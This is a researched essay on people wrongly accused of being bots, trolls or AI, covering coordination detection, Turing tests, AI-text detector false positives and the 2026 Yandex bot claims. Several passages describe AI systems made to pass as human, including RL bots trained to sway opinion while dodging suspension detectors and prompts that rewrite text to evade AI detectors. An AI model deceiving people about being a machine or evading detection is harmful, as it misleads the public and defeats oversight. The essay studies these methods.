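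Despite the project's name, Rotem and Adam thought people, not software, operated the accounts. Adam told the Associated Press (2019) that the network included some real people, and that one person might run tens or hundreds of the other accounts. The agency's report nevertheless began by describing "a network of social media bots". Netanyahu's main rival, Benny Gantz, accused him of "trying to steal the elections" and called for a police investigation into the network's funding, according to i24NEWS's *Network of fake users serving Netanyahu reelection campaign exposed* (2019).

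Several people then said that press coverage of the report had wrongly outed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu calls claim of a fake social media network a bad joke*. Netanyahu seized on this in an interview with Israel Hayom, a newspaper that supported him. He mocked the rival daily Yedioth Ahronoth for its "bot report" and said that it "could not fathom the fact that Likud voters were real people". Bismuth and Lord (2019) took their headline, *On April 9, the bots will vote in droves*, from his joke.

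This is the least settled of the four cases. The report could have been right about hundreds of fake accounts and still included a few genuine supporters, and Netanyahu had an obvious interest in treating their complaints as a rebuttal of the whole report. It is unclear how many of the 554 accounts belonged to ordinary voters, or whether the researchers withdrew their claims about any of them.

### Secret lists, lost caveats and unanswered messages

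Delaware, Ian56 and the Likud supporters could all object within days, because they could see that they had been named. The people on Hamilton 68's list had to wait more than five years. Just after the launch, Meduza (2017) had pointed out that the list was secret, and contrasted the dashboard with PropOrNot, an earlier project that had published its list of alleged propaganda outlets. Publication can also harm people, as it did when it put Delaware's name in the Congressional record as a suspected Russian troll. The makers of Hamilton 68 were right to worry about doing that to someone, but they could have let a few outside researchers see the list in confidence. A random sample of 100 accounts would have shown whether most were real people.

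The accusers published names but not their evidence. Twitter would not say what had connected Delaware to the Internet Research Agency, and British officials presented their analysis only to selected journalists. The people accused could therefore deny the conclusion but couldn't identify the error behind it.

In three of the cases, the accusers had made a more careful claim than the one the public heard. Hamilton 68's makers had written that some accounts belonged to real users, the British officials said they had not called the two accounts automated, and Rotem and Adam believed that people ran the network. The accusers' own presentation contributed to the difference, since few readers look in a methodology document for a qualification that the title contradicts. Hamilton 68's makers chose the heading "Bots and Trolls", the officials named two individuals in a briefing about a Russian campaign,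 and Rotem and Adam called their project Big Bots.

The accusers also made little effort to ask the people concerned. Hamilton 68's makers could hardly do so without giving away their list, and Twitter left Delaware's messages unanswered until a journalist took up his case. Asking does not always work. When VOA's fact-checkers invited Ian56 to establish his identity before they published, he added them to Twitter lists with names like "american-traitors". Still, Sky News later used a single code sent by direct message to confirm that he controlled the account.

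## Can software tell a covert campaign from a genuine movement?

Software can find accounts that act alike, but public posts rarely show whether the people behind them are deceiving anyone. Rotem and Adam were looking for a group of such accounts when they reported a network of Netanyahu supporters. Researchers call the automated version of this search coordination detection, and Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general procedure for it in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*.

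### From shared links to a network

1. Choose a trace, meaning behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common. Examples are posting the same link within seconds, reposting the same messages or uploading the same images.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, post or image. Each cell holds the number of times that account shared that item.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of rows is.
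4. Keep the strongest links between accounts and discard the rest.
5. Read off the clusters of accounts that are still connected, directly or through others.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two accounts shared the same items in the same proportions and 0 when they shared no items in common. Suppose Daisy Fields, the retired nurse, and a man from her evening group chat each shared four articles this week, and three of the articles were the same. Their similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4), or 0.75.

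Researchers usually give more weight to items that few accounts share, because millions of people may share a famous video independently. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that five of them shared counts about seven times as much as one that half of them shared.

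The fourth step needs a cut-off, and Pacheco and colleagues often set it as a percentile. They kept the strongest 1% of links in a study of images from the Hong Kong protests, and the strongest 0.5% in studies of cryptocurrency promotion and of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. A percentile cut-off always keeps some links. If 200,000 pairs of accounts have at least one image in common, the top 1% is 2,000 links, whether the accounts belong to a troll company or to fans of the same singer. The clustering step then sorts whatever is left into groups. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that clustering methods return groups even when the network is random.

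Pacheco and colleagues chose strict cut-offs to reduce false alarms, recommended that someone inspect every cluster, and warned that the method shows neither intent nor authenticity. One of their own clusters illustrates the warning. In tweets from the 2018 US midterm campaign, they linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on 22 October had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated and partly automated, but if their owners had signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws, they were not lying about who they were.

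### Five billion pairs

When bots are rare, even a good detector of single accounts flags mostly real people. Checking pairs of accounts makes this worse, because there are so many more pairs than accounts. A set of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs. A test that wrongly links two independent people only once in a million pairs would still produce about 5,000 false links. If those links fall at random, they will involve about 9,500 different people.

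Now suppose a covert team runs 200 of the accounts. These accounts form 19,900 pairs, and if the test detects half of the pairs, it adds 9,950 true links. Two-thirds of all the links are then correct, but an investigator who flags every linked account will flag about 9,500 other people along with the team's 200 accounts. Only about 2% of the flagged accounts will belong to the team.

Looking for tight clusters should solve this, because random errors rarely form them. Among 5,000 random links, there would be about 500 cases of one account linked to two others but almost no triangles of three accounts all linked to one another, so the team's 200 accounts would stand out.

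The errors are systematic, because shared interests produce the same dense clusters that investigators take as a sign of organisation. Supporters of the same football club, for example, all resemble one another because of that interest.

### Members of Congress as a suspected operation

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested coordination detection on communities that nobody thought were fake. They compared ten influence operations that Twitter had linked to states with 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to security researchers and 543 chosen at random. In each community, they mapped who reposted whom, and which accounts posted the same text, hashtag, link or mention within a minute of each other. They then trained a random forest, the type of classifier Botometer uses,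 on the size and shape of these networks.

When the classifier had already seen earlier activity from the same groups, up to 98.5% of its alarms were right. With the same set-up, 60% of its alarms were right on groups it had never seen, and only 28% when there were nine ordinary communities for each operation. The unseen groups are the realistic test, because platforms want to catch new operations. The 60% figure implies that the classifier flagged roughly a fifth to a third of ordinary communities. If one community in a hundred were an operation, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right.

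Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often misclassified an ordinary community as an operation. They could explain three of them. Members of Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency that February on another, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. The other seven days had rather little coordinated activity and no obvious cause.

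Many groups of real people coordinate what they post. A union may email its members a ready-made message and ask them to post it at noon on the day of a strike vote. A church may ask its congregation to share the same Easter poster, and a pop group's fans may agree to post a hashtag at the same hour so that it trends. Software that flags these people as coordinated is correct, and the false alarm comes when someone takes the flag to mean that they are fake.

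*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) gives online fandoms as an example of harmless, authentic coordination. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had good results in finding coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. Vargas and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classification would overestimate the number of accounts in disinformation campaigns.

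Police forces already monitor social media to disrupt protests, sometimes by arresting organisers in advance. Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021), in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, worry that a good detector would show police who the organisers are. They therefore propose looking only for nearly simultaneous actions, in their case within five minutes, because grassroots organisers are unlikely to automate their posts. They found that shared hashtags could strongly connect people who held opposite views, so they also required two matching items in one post, such as a hashtag and a link.

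This restriction is sensible, but real people can also act within minutes of each other. The union members posting at noon would fall within the five-minute limit, and Congress set off false alarms even though Vargas and colleagues used a one-minute window for hashtags. Magelinski and colleagues note that someone could make an innocent account look coordinated by building a network around it. Anyone with a few dozen bots could do this to Daisy by having them repost whatever she reposts. Magelinski and colleagues want human review of the results and a right of appeal.

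### How alike would strangers be?

A better method than a percentile is to work out how similar two accounts would be if they had acted independently, and flag only pairs that are much more similar than that. Statisticians call this a null model. Silva and colleagues use a fast approximation of randomly shuffling the shared items among accounts while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions in which two accounts are at least as similar as they really were, so a small p-value means their similarity would be unlikely if they had acted independently.

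They applied this to hashtags in data on an operation linked to Cuba. Two accounts that had each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2 by chance alone. For accounts with 500 uses, it was above 0.9. A pair of quiet accounts and a pair of busy ones both had a similarity of about 0.74. That was surprisingly high for the quiet pair (p below 0.01) but lower than chance would predict for the busy pair (p above 0.9). A fixed cut-off would have treated the two pairs the same. Daisy makes 500 reposts in less than a week, so she would resemble many strangers on a measure like this.

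Silva and colleagues also examined about 800,000 linked pairs. Fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. When they used the p-values to rank accounts in nine operations, their best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. The AUC was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. They acknowledge that their model ignores topics and communities, so some of the overlap that is unlikely under the model may come from shared interests.

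Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models on 26 known operations. They looked at seven kinds of behaviour, such as reposting or sharing links, and calculated how often the operations should be easy to detect.

| Timing that the null model puts down to chance | Networks in which the operation should be easy to detect |
|---|---|
| Being active in the same overall period | 84% |
| Each account's own active period | 81% |
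| Each account's usual days and hours | 54% |
| The rise and fall in each item's popularity | 36% |

The more ordinary behaviour a null model allows for, the fewer operations it detects. The first two models made ordinary accounts look somewhat coordinated, while the last detected no sign of the operation in half of the networks. Choosing between the models requires an assumption about how ordinary people behave, and no calculation on the same data can show which assumption is right.

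The study's other result is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on clusters. Under every null model, the search found a group denser than chance in almost every network, whether or not that group was the operation. When Iannucci and colleagues combined the evidence from all seven behaviours, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The rest were ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics, though a few may have been operatives whom Twitter never caught. These groups also looked 1.5 to 3.8 times as coordinated as the real operations.

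They also worked out how strong the evidence must be before software can notice a team hidden in a crowd. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. The fast tests they analysed can detect a team of $k$ accounts among $n$ if its pairs have an average score above

$$\min\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right)$$

Among 100,000 accounts, a team of 1,000 needs an average pair score of about 0.14 to be detectable, and a team of 100 needs 3.2. A team of ten needs 35, but a pair that shares a single item can score at most 3.6. The formula assumes that every pair can be compared, and the required score is lower when most pairs have nothing in common. But a small, careful team can easily stay hidden in a large crowd, so a clean result does not show that a movement is free of covert accounts.

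Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary ones can overturn a published finding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the search with a control group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts run for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed close to Qatar's, but they did not interact significantly more than the control group did (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies). No pair of states showed significant coordination. The test could still have missed a modest amount of cooperation, because Qatar's operation had only 29 accounts in the data.

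### K-pop fans in Chile

Mass protests began in Chile on 18 October 2019. That December, the newspaper La Tercera published a 112-page "big data" report on the protests, based on a reported 60 million comments. Dazed, a British magazine, found it odd that the report described the young people involved as K-pop fans and listed the genre among their influences, alongside Russian news networks and celebrity activists. According to an information request reproduced by Chile's Interior Ministry (2020), the report also claimed that 31% of the people who wrote "agitation" messages were outside Chile and that young people's main influencer was the singer Mon Laferte.

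In reply to another request, Chile's Interior Ministry said that a third party had given this report to the national intelligence agency. It said the government had not commissioned or produced the report and that no public money had been spent on it. People often call it a government report, which is therefore only partly right.

The K-pop finding has a simple explanation. According to El Periodista's *Censura y perfilamiento de las plataformas* (2020), a slide presentation, accounts that had posted about K-pop, celebrities, football or veganism before 18 October began to share political content and reports of human rights violations. Anyone who analysed those accounts would find K-pop in their history, as well as football. Showing that K-pop had anything to do with the protests would have required comparing the protesters with other young Chileans online. The 31% needs a comparison too,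 since Chileans living abroad and foreigners following the news also post about a crisis in Chile.

### A rule against deception

Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour forbids deception but allows people to act together. Meta's current version applies when false identities are central to the operation and its operators try to evade detection or appear authentic, whatever the content. The union, the church and the fans would all comply if they used their own accounts.

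The content of posts often doesn't help to distinguish a covert campaign from a genuine movement. In October 2018 Facebook removed 559 pages and 251 accounts for spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and said that posts by such accounts were often "indistinguishable from legitimate political debate" (Facebook, 2018).

In September 2021 Facebook added a policy against "coordinated social harm", which can apply to groups of real people. It first used the policy on Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid restrictions, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). The policy let Facebook act against the movement without claiming its supporters were fake.

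Platforms can look for deception in their private records. In a case that Facebook (2018) announced that July, its investigators could see who had administered each page, which IP addresses the accounts used, and how they had paid for about 150 advertisements. They also found that the operators had hidden behind virtual private networks and internet phone services.

Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, explained in the same announcement that even this evidence did not identify the operators. He warned against reading too much into apparent coordination between groups, because "coincidences can happen". Sharing a secret, such as unpublished stolen data, is much stronger evidence that two groups are connected than interacting in public.

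### A fake host and a real protest

The July 2018 announcement concerned 32 pages and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. One page, Resisters, presented itself as a feminist group. It co-hosted "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest against a white-supremacist rally planned for that August in Washington. The event's co-hosts also included five pages that Facebook considered legitimate.

The evidence against Resisters was substantial but did not prove who ran it. An account belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll company, had been one of its administrators for seven minutes, and another Agency account had shared one of its events. DFRLab also pointed to "non-native" phrasing in Resisters' posts, though similar evidence had misled specialists about Ian56 a few months earlier. Facebook said it had no firm proof of who was responsible, and that authentic political groups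 had interacted with the Agency's content in the past.

Facebook removed the whole event because of its concern about one host, HuffPost reported. About 2,600 users had said they were interested, and more than 600 had said they would attend. Facebook told these users and the other hosts what had happened, but an organiser interviewed in Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page* said the groups had lost contact with the people they had reached. EFF, a digital rights organisation, objected that the organisers had no chance to dispute the claims before the removal.

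The protest was real. Mark Lance of the Shut It Down D.C. coalition told WPSU (2018) that activists had been planning it since June, at first offline. Another activist, David Robin, told WGBH (2018) that his group was one of 15 to 20 involved.

It is less clear who created the event page. Facebook said Resisters created it, but the organiser Dylan Petrohilos told DCist that a group called Workers Against Racism did. That group disputed his account, according to Gizmodo.

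Facebook knew that the five other hosts were genuine and said so on the day. Its software had not mistaken the activists for trolls, but the company wrongly removed their event along with the fake page. Meta's current rule allows a better response, which is to remove the operators who co-opt an authentic group and let the uninvolved people stay.

### Real recruits

Investigators reply that "we are real people" does not rebut a charge of covert influence, because these operations aim to recruit real people. DFRLab described Resisters as the event's main host and said that none of the other hosts was suspect. In its view, the page had "infiltrated the genuine protest community". The Outline noted that in 2016 the Internet Research Agency had persuaded Trump supporters to build a cage on a pickup truck, with someone inside it playing Hillary Clinton, and had organised protests while posing as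 Black Lives Matter activists. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) uses the phrases "unwitting agents" and "sincere activists" for people drawn into state operations.

Facebook's figures for the 2018 network support the investigators. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the removed pages, about 9,000 for every page or account the company took down. The pages had created about 30 events, and 1,400 people said they would attend the largest. So if software mapped everyone who spread the network's material, nearly all of them would be outside the operation, and most would probably be real people who agreed with the material. A covert organiser can therefore have a genuine following.

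The investigators also have a good argument for using the software despite its false alarms. Tools that score accounts one at a time would miss many of the groups that Pacheco and colleagues found, because in two of the three studies where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of people. Iannucci and colleagues found that the accounts in the 26 operations they studied made little effort to imitate ordinary people's timing, and suggest that platforms may mainly catch operations like these. If so, better-disguised operations would be missing from the data researchers use to test their methods.

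An investigator with access to private records can use a cluster as a lead to decide which accounts to examine. Those records may show that one person runs forty of them or that each has a different owner. In the Resisters case, Facebook began with the troll company's known accounts and followed up thousands of leads, many of which came to nothing. It reached the fake page through a shared event and an account that had been an administrator of the page for seven minutes.

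## How often are people mistaken for AI?

Platforms can check an account against private records, but most people online can judge only by the writing. Now that language models can hold a conversation, some readers mistake a person's writing for a machine's. Nobody has measured how often this happens in everyday life, where readers rarely learn whether the writer was human. In experiments, where researchers know who is human, judges have mistaken between 13% and 73% of real people for machines, depending on the set-up.

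### Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a program. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge had five minutes with one partner. Judges identified real people as human 67% of the time, so they mistook about one in three for a machine. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

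In a later version by the same researchers, each judge talked to a person and a program at once and had to pick the person, so every win for the program meant that a judge had mistaken a human for AI. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% when they did not. Judges still did poorly in a longer test with 205 new participants, Dolan (2026) reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

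Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish speakers to be better at telling people from machines, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, but their 36 judges did no better than chance. Speech is harder to fake, and no system passed the spoken test in *Human or Machine?* (2026), but judges still mistook some real speakers for machines.

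| Test | Real people judged to be the machine |
|---|---|
| One partner, five minutes | 33% |
| Person against GPT-4.5 playing a character | 73% |
| Person against GPT-4.5 without a character | 36% |
| Person against GPT-5 playing a character, 15 minutes | 59% |
| Person against ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| Person against ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | 44% (8% undecided) |
| Spoken dialogue, English | 13% |
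| Spoken dialogue, Chinese | 30% |

These percentages don't apply to social media, where people aren't told to expect a machine and so accuse less readily. The likelihood ratio is a better guide. In the 2024 test, judges said "machine" in 46% of the conversations with GPT-4 and 33% of those with people, a ratio of 1.4. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives a deliberately conservative estimate that machine-written text is marginal on Reddit overall but reaches 9% in some communities in some months. Where 9% of comments come from machines, a judge with the same ratio who called a comment machine-written would be right about 12% of the time.

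### A small network with 80 bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable such suspicions are when several people share them. Its data come from a five-day experiment on a social network built for research, where 225 accounts belonged to people and 80 (26.2%) to bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to shift opinion on four topics, such as a wealth tax, while avoiding suspension by an automatic detector. Each day the participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

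| Reports received | Accounts | Bots among them | Chance of being a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 38 | 16.7% |
| One | 30 | 14 | 46.7% |
| Two | 19 | 12 | 63.2% |
| Four | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

(The table leaves out 21 accounts with three reports or more than four.)

The chance that a reported account is a bot rises steeply with the number of reports, but an account with a single report was still slightly more likely to belong to a person. Participants reported 35 real people in all, or 16% of the 225 people and up to 41% of the 86 who used the platform.

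The chance that a reported account was a bot also depends on how common bots were. If 5% of accounts had been bots and people had reported just as accurately, an account with one report would have had an 11% chance of being a bot, rising to 20% with two reports and 47% with four. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on one real person who received four reports.

La Gatta and colleagues then compared the crowd with software. They gave more weight to reports from participants who had been right more often.

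| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, weighted | 67% | 51% |
| Best AI model trained only on older data (by precision) | 56% | 60% |
| A language model retrained on the experiment's accounts | 71% | 79% |
| Several retrained AI models combined | 83% | 68% |
| The same combination plus participants' reports | 87% | 68% |

Adding people helped because they and the software made different mistakes, and their verdicts agreed barely more often than they would by chance. La Gatta and colleagues recommend that platforms combine the two. They also report an even higher overall score, 0.80, for another way of combining them, but this can't be right because the score is a kind of average of precision and recall, which were 0.74 and 0.75.

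The best combination's 87% precision would also be lower where bots are rarer. About half of the accounts in the comparison were bots, since a detector that labelled every account a bot had a precision of 51%. If 26% of accounts were bots, the best combination's precision would fall to about 70%, and if 5% were, to about 25%. The retraining also needed labelled accounts from the same campaign, which a platform would not have when a campaign begins.

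### Software that judges writing

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Many measure how predictable the wording is, because models tend to choose likely words, but people with a limited vocabulary tend to do the same.

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but were almost perfect on the American ones. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review. The detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after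 ChatGPT simplified them.

In *Style as a Confound*, a much larger audit, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each with a version corrected by a professional editor. Nearly every flag on manuscripts written between 2018 and 2022 is a false alarm, because ChatGPT could not yet have had much influence.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
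|---|---|---|
| Four that use word-predictability statistics | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Four others, including Binoculars | 0.0–0.6% | 0.1–0.6% |

The same corrections made one detector more likely to flag a text and another less likely, so asking an editor for help does not reliably prevent a false alarm. The detectors in the last row have low false-alarm rates, but to be good they would also need to catch a useful share of machine-written manuscripts, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 0%.

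All the writers in this audit were non-native speakers, so it can't show whether they fare worse than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, did compare groups. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. With posts cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Some of the flagged posts may also have been machine-written.

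That detector is built on a language model called RoBERTa, and flagged under 2% of Reddit posts. The RoBERTa detector that Park and colleagues tested, also from 2019, flagged 93% of academic manuscripts. A false positive rate measured on one kind of writing is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from encyclopedia, news and product-review texts, on which a single threshold gives very different false positive rates. It proposes that a detector give no verdict when the evidence is weak, and that nobody judge an individual on a short-text detector's result alone. This advice applies to most social media posts, which are short.

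### Why imitation defeats style

Suppose 40% of people leave out commas when they chat, and 10% of chatbot replies do. A missing comma is four times as common among people, so it is fairly good evidence of a human. The bot's operator then instructs it to leave out commas more often, and now 40% of its replies lack them too. The likelihood ratio drops to 1, and the cue no longer helps tell people from bots. If 80% of the bot's replies lacked commas, a missing comma would be evidence of a bot. Operators can give a model similar instructions about any habit that readers can notice and describe.

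The Finnish judges had reached this last stage. ChatGPT 5.2 had written itself instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions. In 23 judgements, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. When they were wrong, they mistook the person, who had written more carefully, for the machine. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked best, but they relied on such questions in only 24 of 178 judgements.

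Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, measured the effect of imitation using 557 pairs of transcripts from the English-language test. One transcript in each pair was a conversation between two people, and the other was between a person and a program. Human judges had picked the right one 69% of the time when the program had no character to play and 40% when it did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, fell from 96% to 59%. (Language models used to be worse judges still: in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-4 recognised only 35% of real people as human.)

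GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on word statistics, was about as accurate when the program played a character, and it identified the machine in 89% of pairs overall. So a change of tone that fools readers may not fool a statistical detector. But exactly one conversation in each pair involved a machine, and GPTZero was given that information. When it had to classify conversations one at a time, as people do when judging a stranger, its accuracy was 77%. The chatbots in the test were also older than the judges, and GPTZero had trouble with ELIZA, which doesn't choose words the way language models do. Other instructions can also defeat statistical detectors. Liang and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in "literary language" cut the detection rate from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

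### Accounts run by language models

*TRACE-Bot* looks for these accounts by combining profile details and patterns of posting and replying with the scores that two AI-text detectors give to an account's posts. It correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in one test set and 97.50% in another.

Text contributed least to *TRACE-Bot*'s accuracy. The system was 82% and 80% accurate with posts alone, and 98.46% and 99% accurate with profile details alone, which matched or beat the full system. It uses two text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. In Park and colleagues' audit, Fast-DetectGPT had flagged a quarter of the human manuscripts and GLTR nearly all of them. *TRACE-Bot* limits the effect of such errors by using the detectors' scores as evidence rather than final decisions.

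These results don't establish that profiles give these bots away. The first test set pairs bots from 2023 with people from collections made in 2019 or earlier, and the profile details include each account's creation date. The system may partly have learned which collection an account came from, as earlier detectors did with tweets about earthquakes. The second set's bots come from a simulation, and both sets cover only English.

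The first set contained 228 people, and *TRACE-Bot* wrongly flagged about four of them, or 1.8%. At that rate, if one account in twenty were run by a language model, about 75% of the accounts it flagged would be flagged correctly. If one in a hundred were, about 36% would be.

### "This was written by AI"

Ordinary users also make the accusation, often without any software. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews.

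Dibia found two kinds of accusation. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean bland or formulaic. Several books on programming and computer security were older than ChatGPT, so any accusation against them could not be literally true. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently cited specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist, and they were probably right. Dibia also cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, whereas people in six other experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time.

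Most accusers don't know whether they can recognize AI writing. In a survey for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), most respondents felt able to tell it from human writing, but the people interviewed often could not. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users work out together whether media are real, suggests that groups may do better than individuals. But if everyone in a group trusts the same outdated cue, they will make the same mistake.

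Students face the accusation from teachers, who can punish them. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers said so twice as often as white or Latino ones. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts by students who said the same, which drew nearly 4,900 comments. More than a quarter of the posts named Turnitin, whose software many universities use. Neither source gives the rate of false accusations, because some of these students may have been lying and the wrongly accused have more reason to post than students caught using AI.

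### The accounts nobody suspects

Being slow to accuse also does harm. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, 38 of the 80 bots received no reports, although participants were looking for bots and could earn money by finding them. Benjamin Bergen, who helped run the Turing tests, warns that people want to use such bots to get strangers to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. A platform that acted only on accounts with four reports would wrongly punish very few people but would leave most of the bots in place.

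Evidence that doesn't depend on style may reduce both errors. Ferrara (2026) predicted in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a review first published in 2023, that language cues would weaken, and recommended looking at networks and behaviour instead. *TRACE-Bot* offers some support. Without numerical data on profiles and activity, it caught just as many bots in the first test set but wrongly flagged about 15% of people instead of 1.8%. On the simulated bots, though, posting patterns alone gave only 55% accuracy.

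An account's age is harder to imitate. Someone who was arguing with her neighbours online in 2015 was not a language model then, and an operator can't create that history now. But an operator can buy or steal an old account, so a sudden change in its habits matters more than its age. A real person who joined last month has no such history to show.

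## Why do people see bots where there are none?

People who mistake a stranger for a bot have usually read something the stranger wrote. But in October 2026, many people concluded, without looking at any of the accounts, that large groups of social media users had been Russian bots. They relied on charts and a feeling that the internet had become more pleasant.

### The week the bots went quiet

Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, on 8, 9 and 11 October, according to Maldita.es' *Preguntas y respuestas de la caída de los servidores Yandex* (2026). Yandex suspended all operations at the third site, in Vladimir, and the strikes disrupted more than 80 of its cloud services, according to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a running collection of press reports and checks.

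Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, publishes charts of the automated requests from each network. On 11 October the line for Yandex's network fell almost to zero, and people widely shared the chart as proof that Russia's propaganda bots had gone offline. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, noted that bots had made 99.6% of that network's requests in the 48 hours shown. It also reported that the drop had sharply reduced the work of Russian bots that spread disinformation and support pro-Russian parties in Europe.

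A second chart seemed to show a collapse in online activity around Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it with the words "If confirmed, this is telling" (Watson, 2026, *Ukraine did not Stop the Russian Bots*). Another user cited a 56% fall in AfD activity as proof that Russia was influencing German elections.

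Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also said that the strikes on Yandex had left fewer bots promoting pro-Kremlin hate (Allnutt, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*). Other people applied the idea to different political causes, some saying that accounts supporting Donald Trump had gone quiet and others pointing to a drop in posts on X containing "Free Palestine" or "Genocide".

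These claims were also about real people. If the strikes had halved the AfD's online support, about half of that support would have depended on Russian machines.

### What the charts counted

Cloudflare's chart was genuine, but it counted automated visits to websites, not social media bots. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that the widely shared screenshot showed "verified bots", whose operators' identities Cloudflare has confirmed. Most of Yandex's verified bots are crawlers for its search engine. Holnburger, who works at CeMAS, a German centre that monitors disinformation, adds that Cloudflare could hardly measure social bots because they imitate people. Cloudflare also sees only the traffic of websites that use its services.

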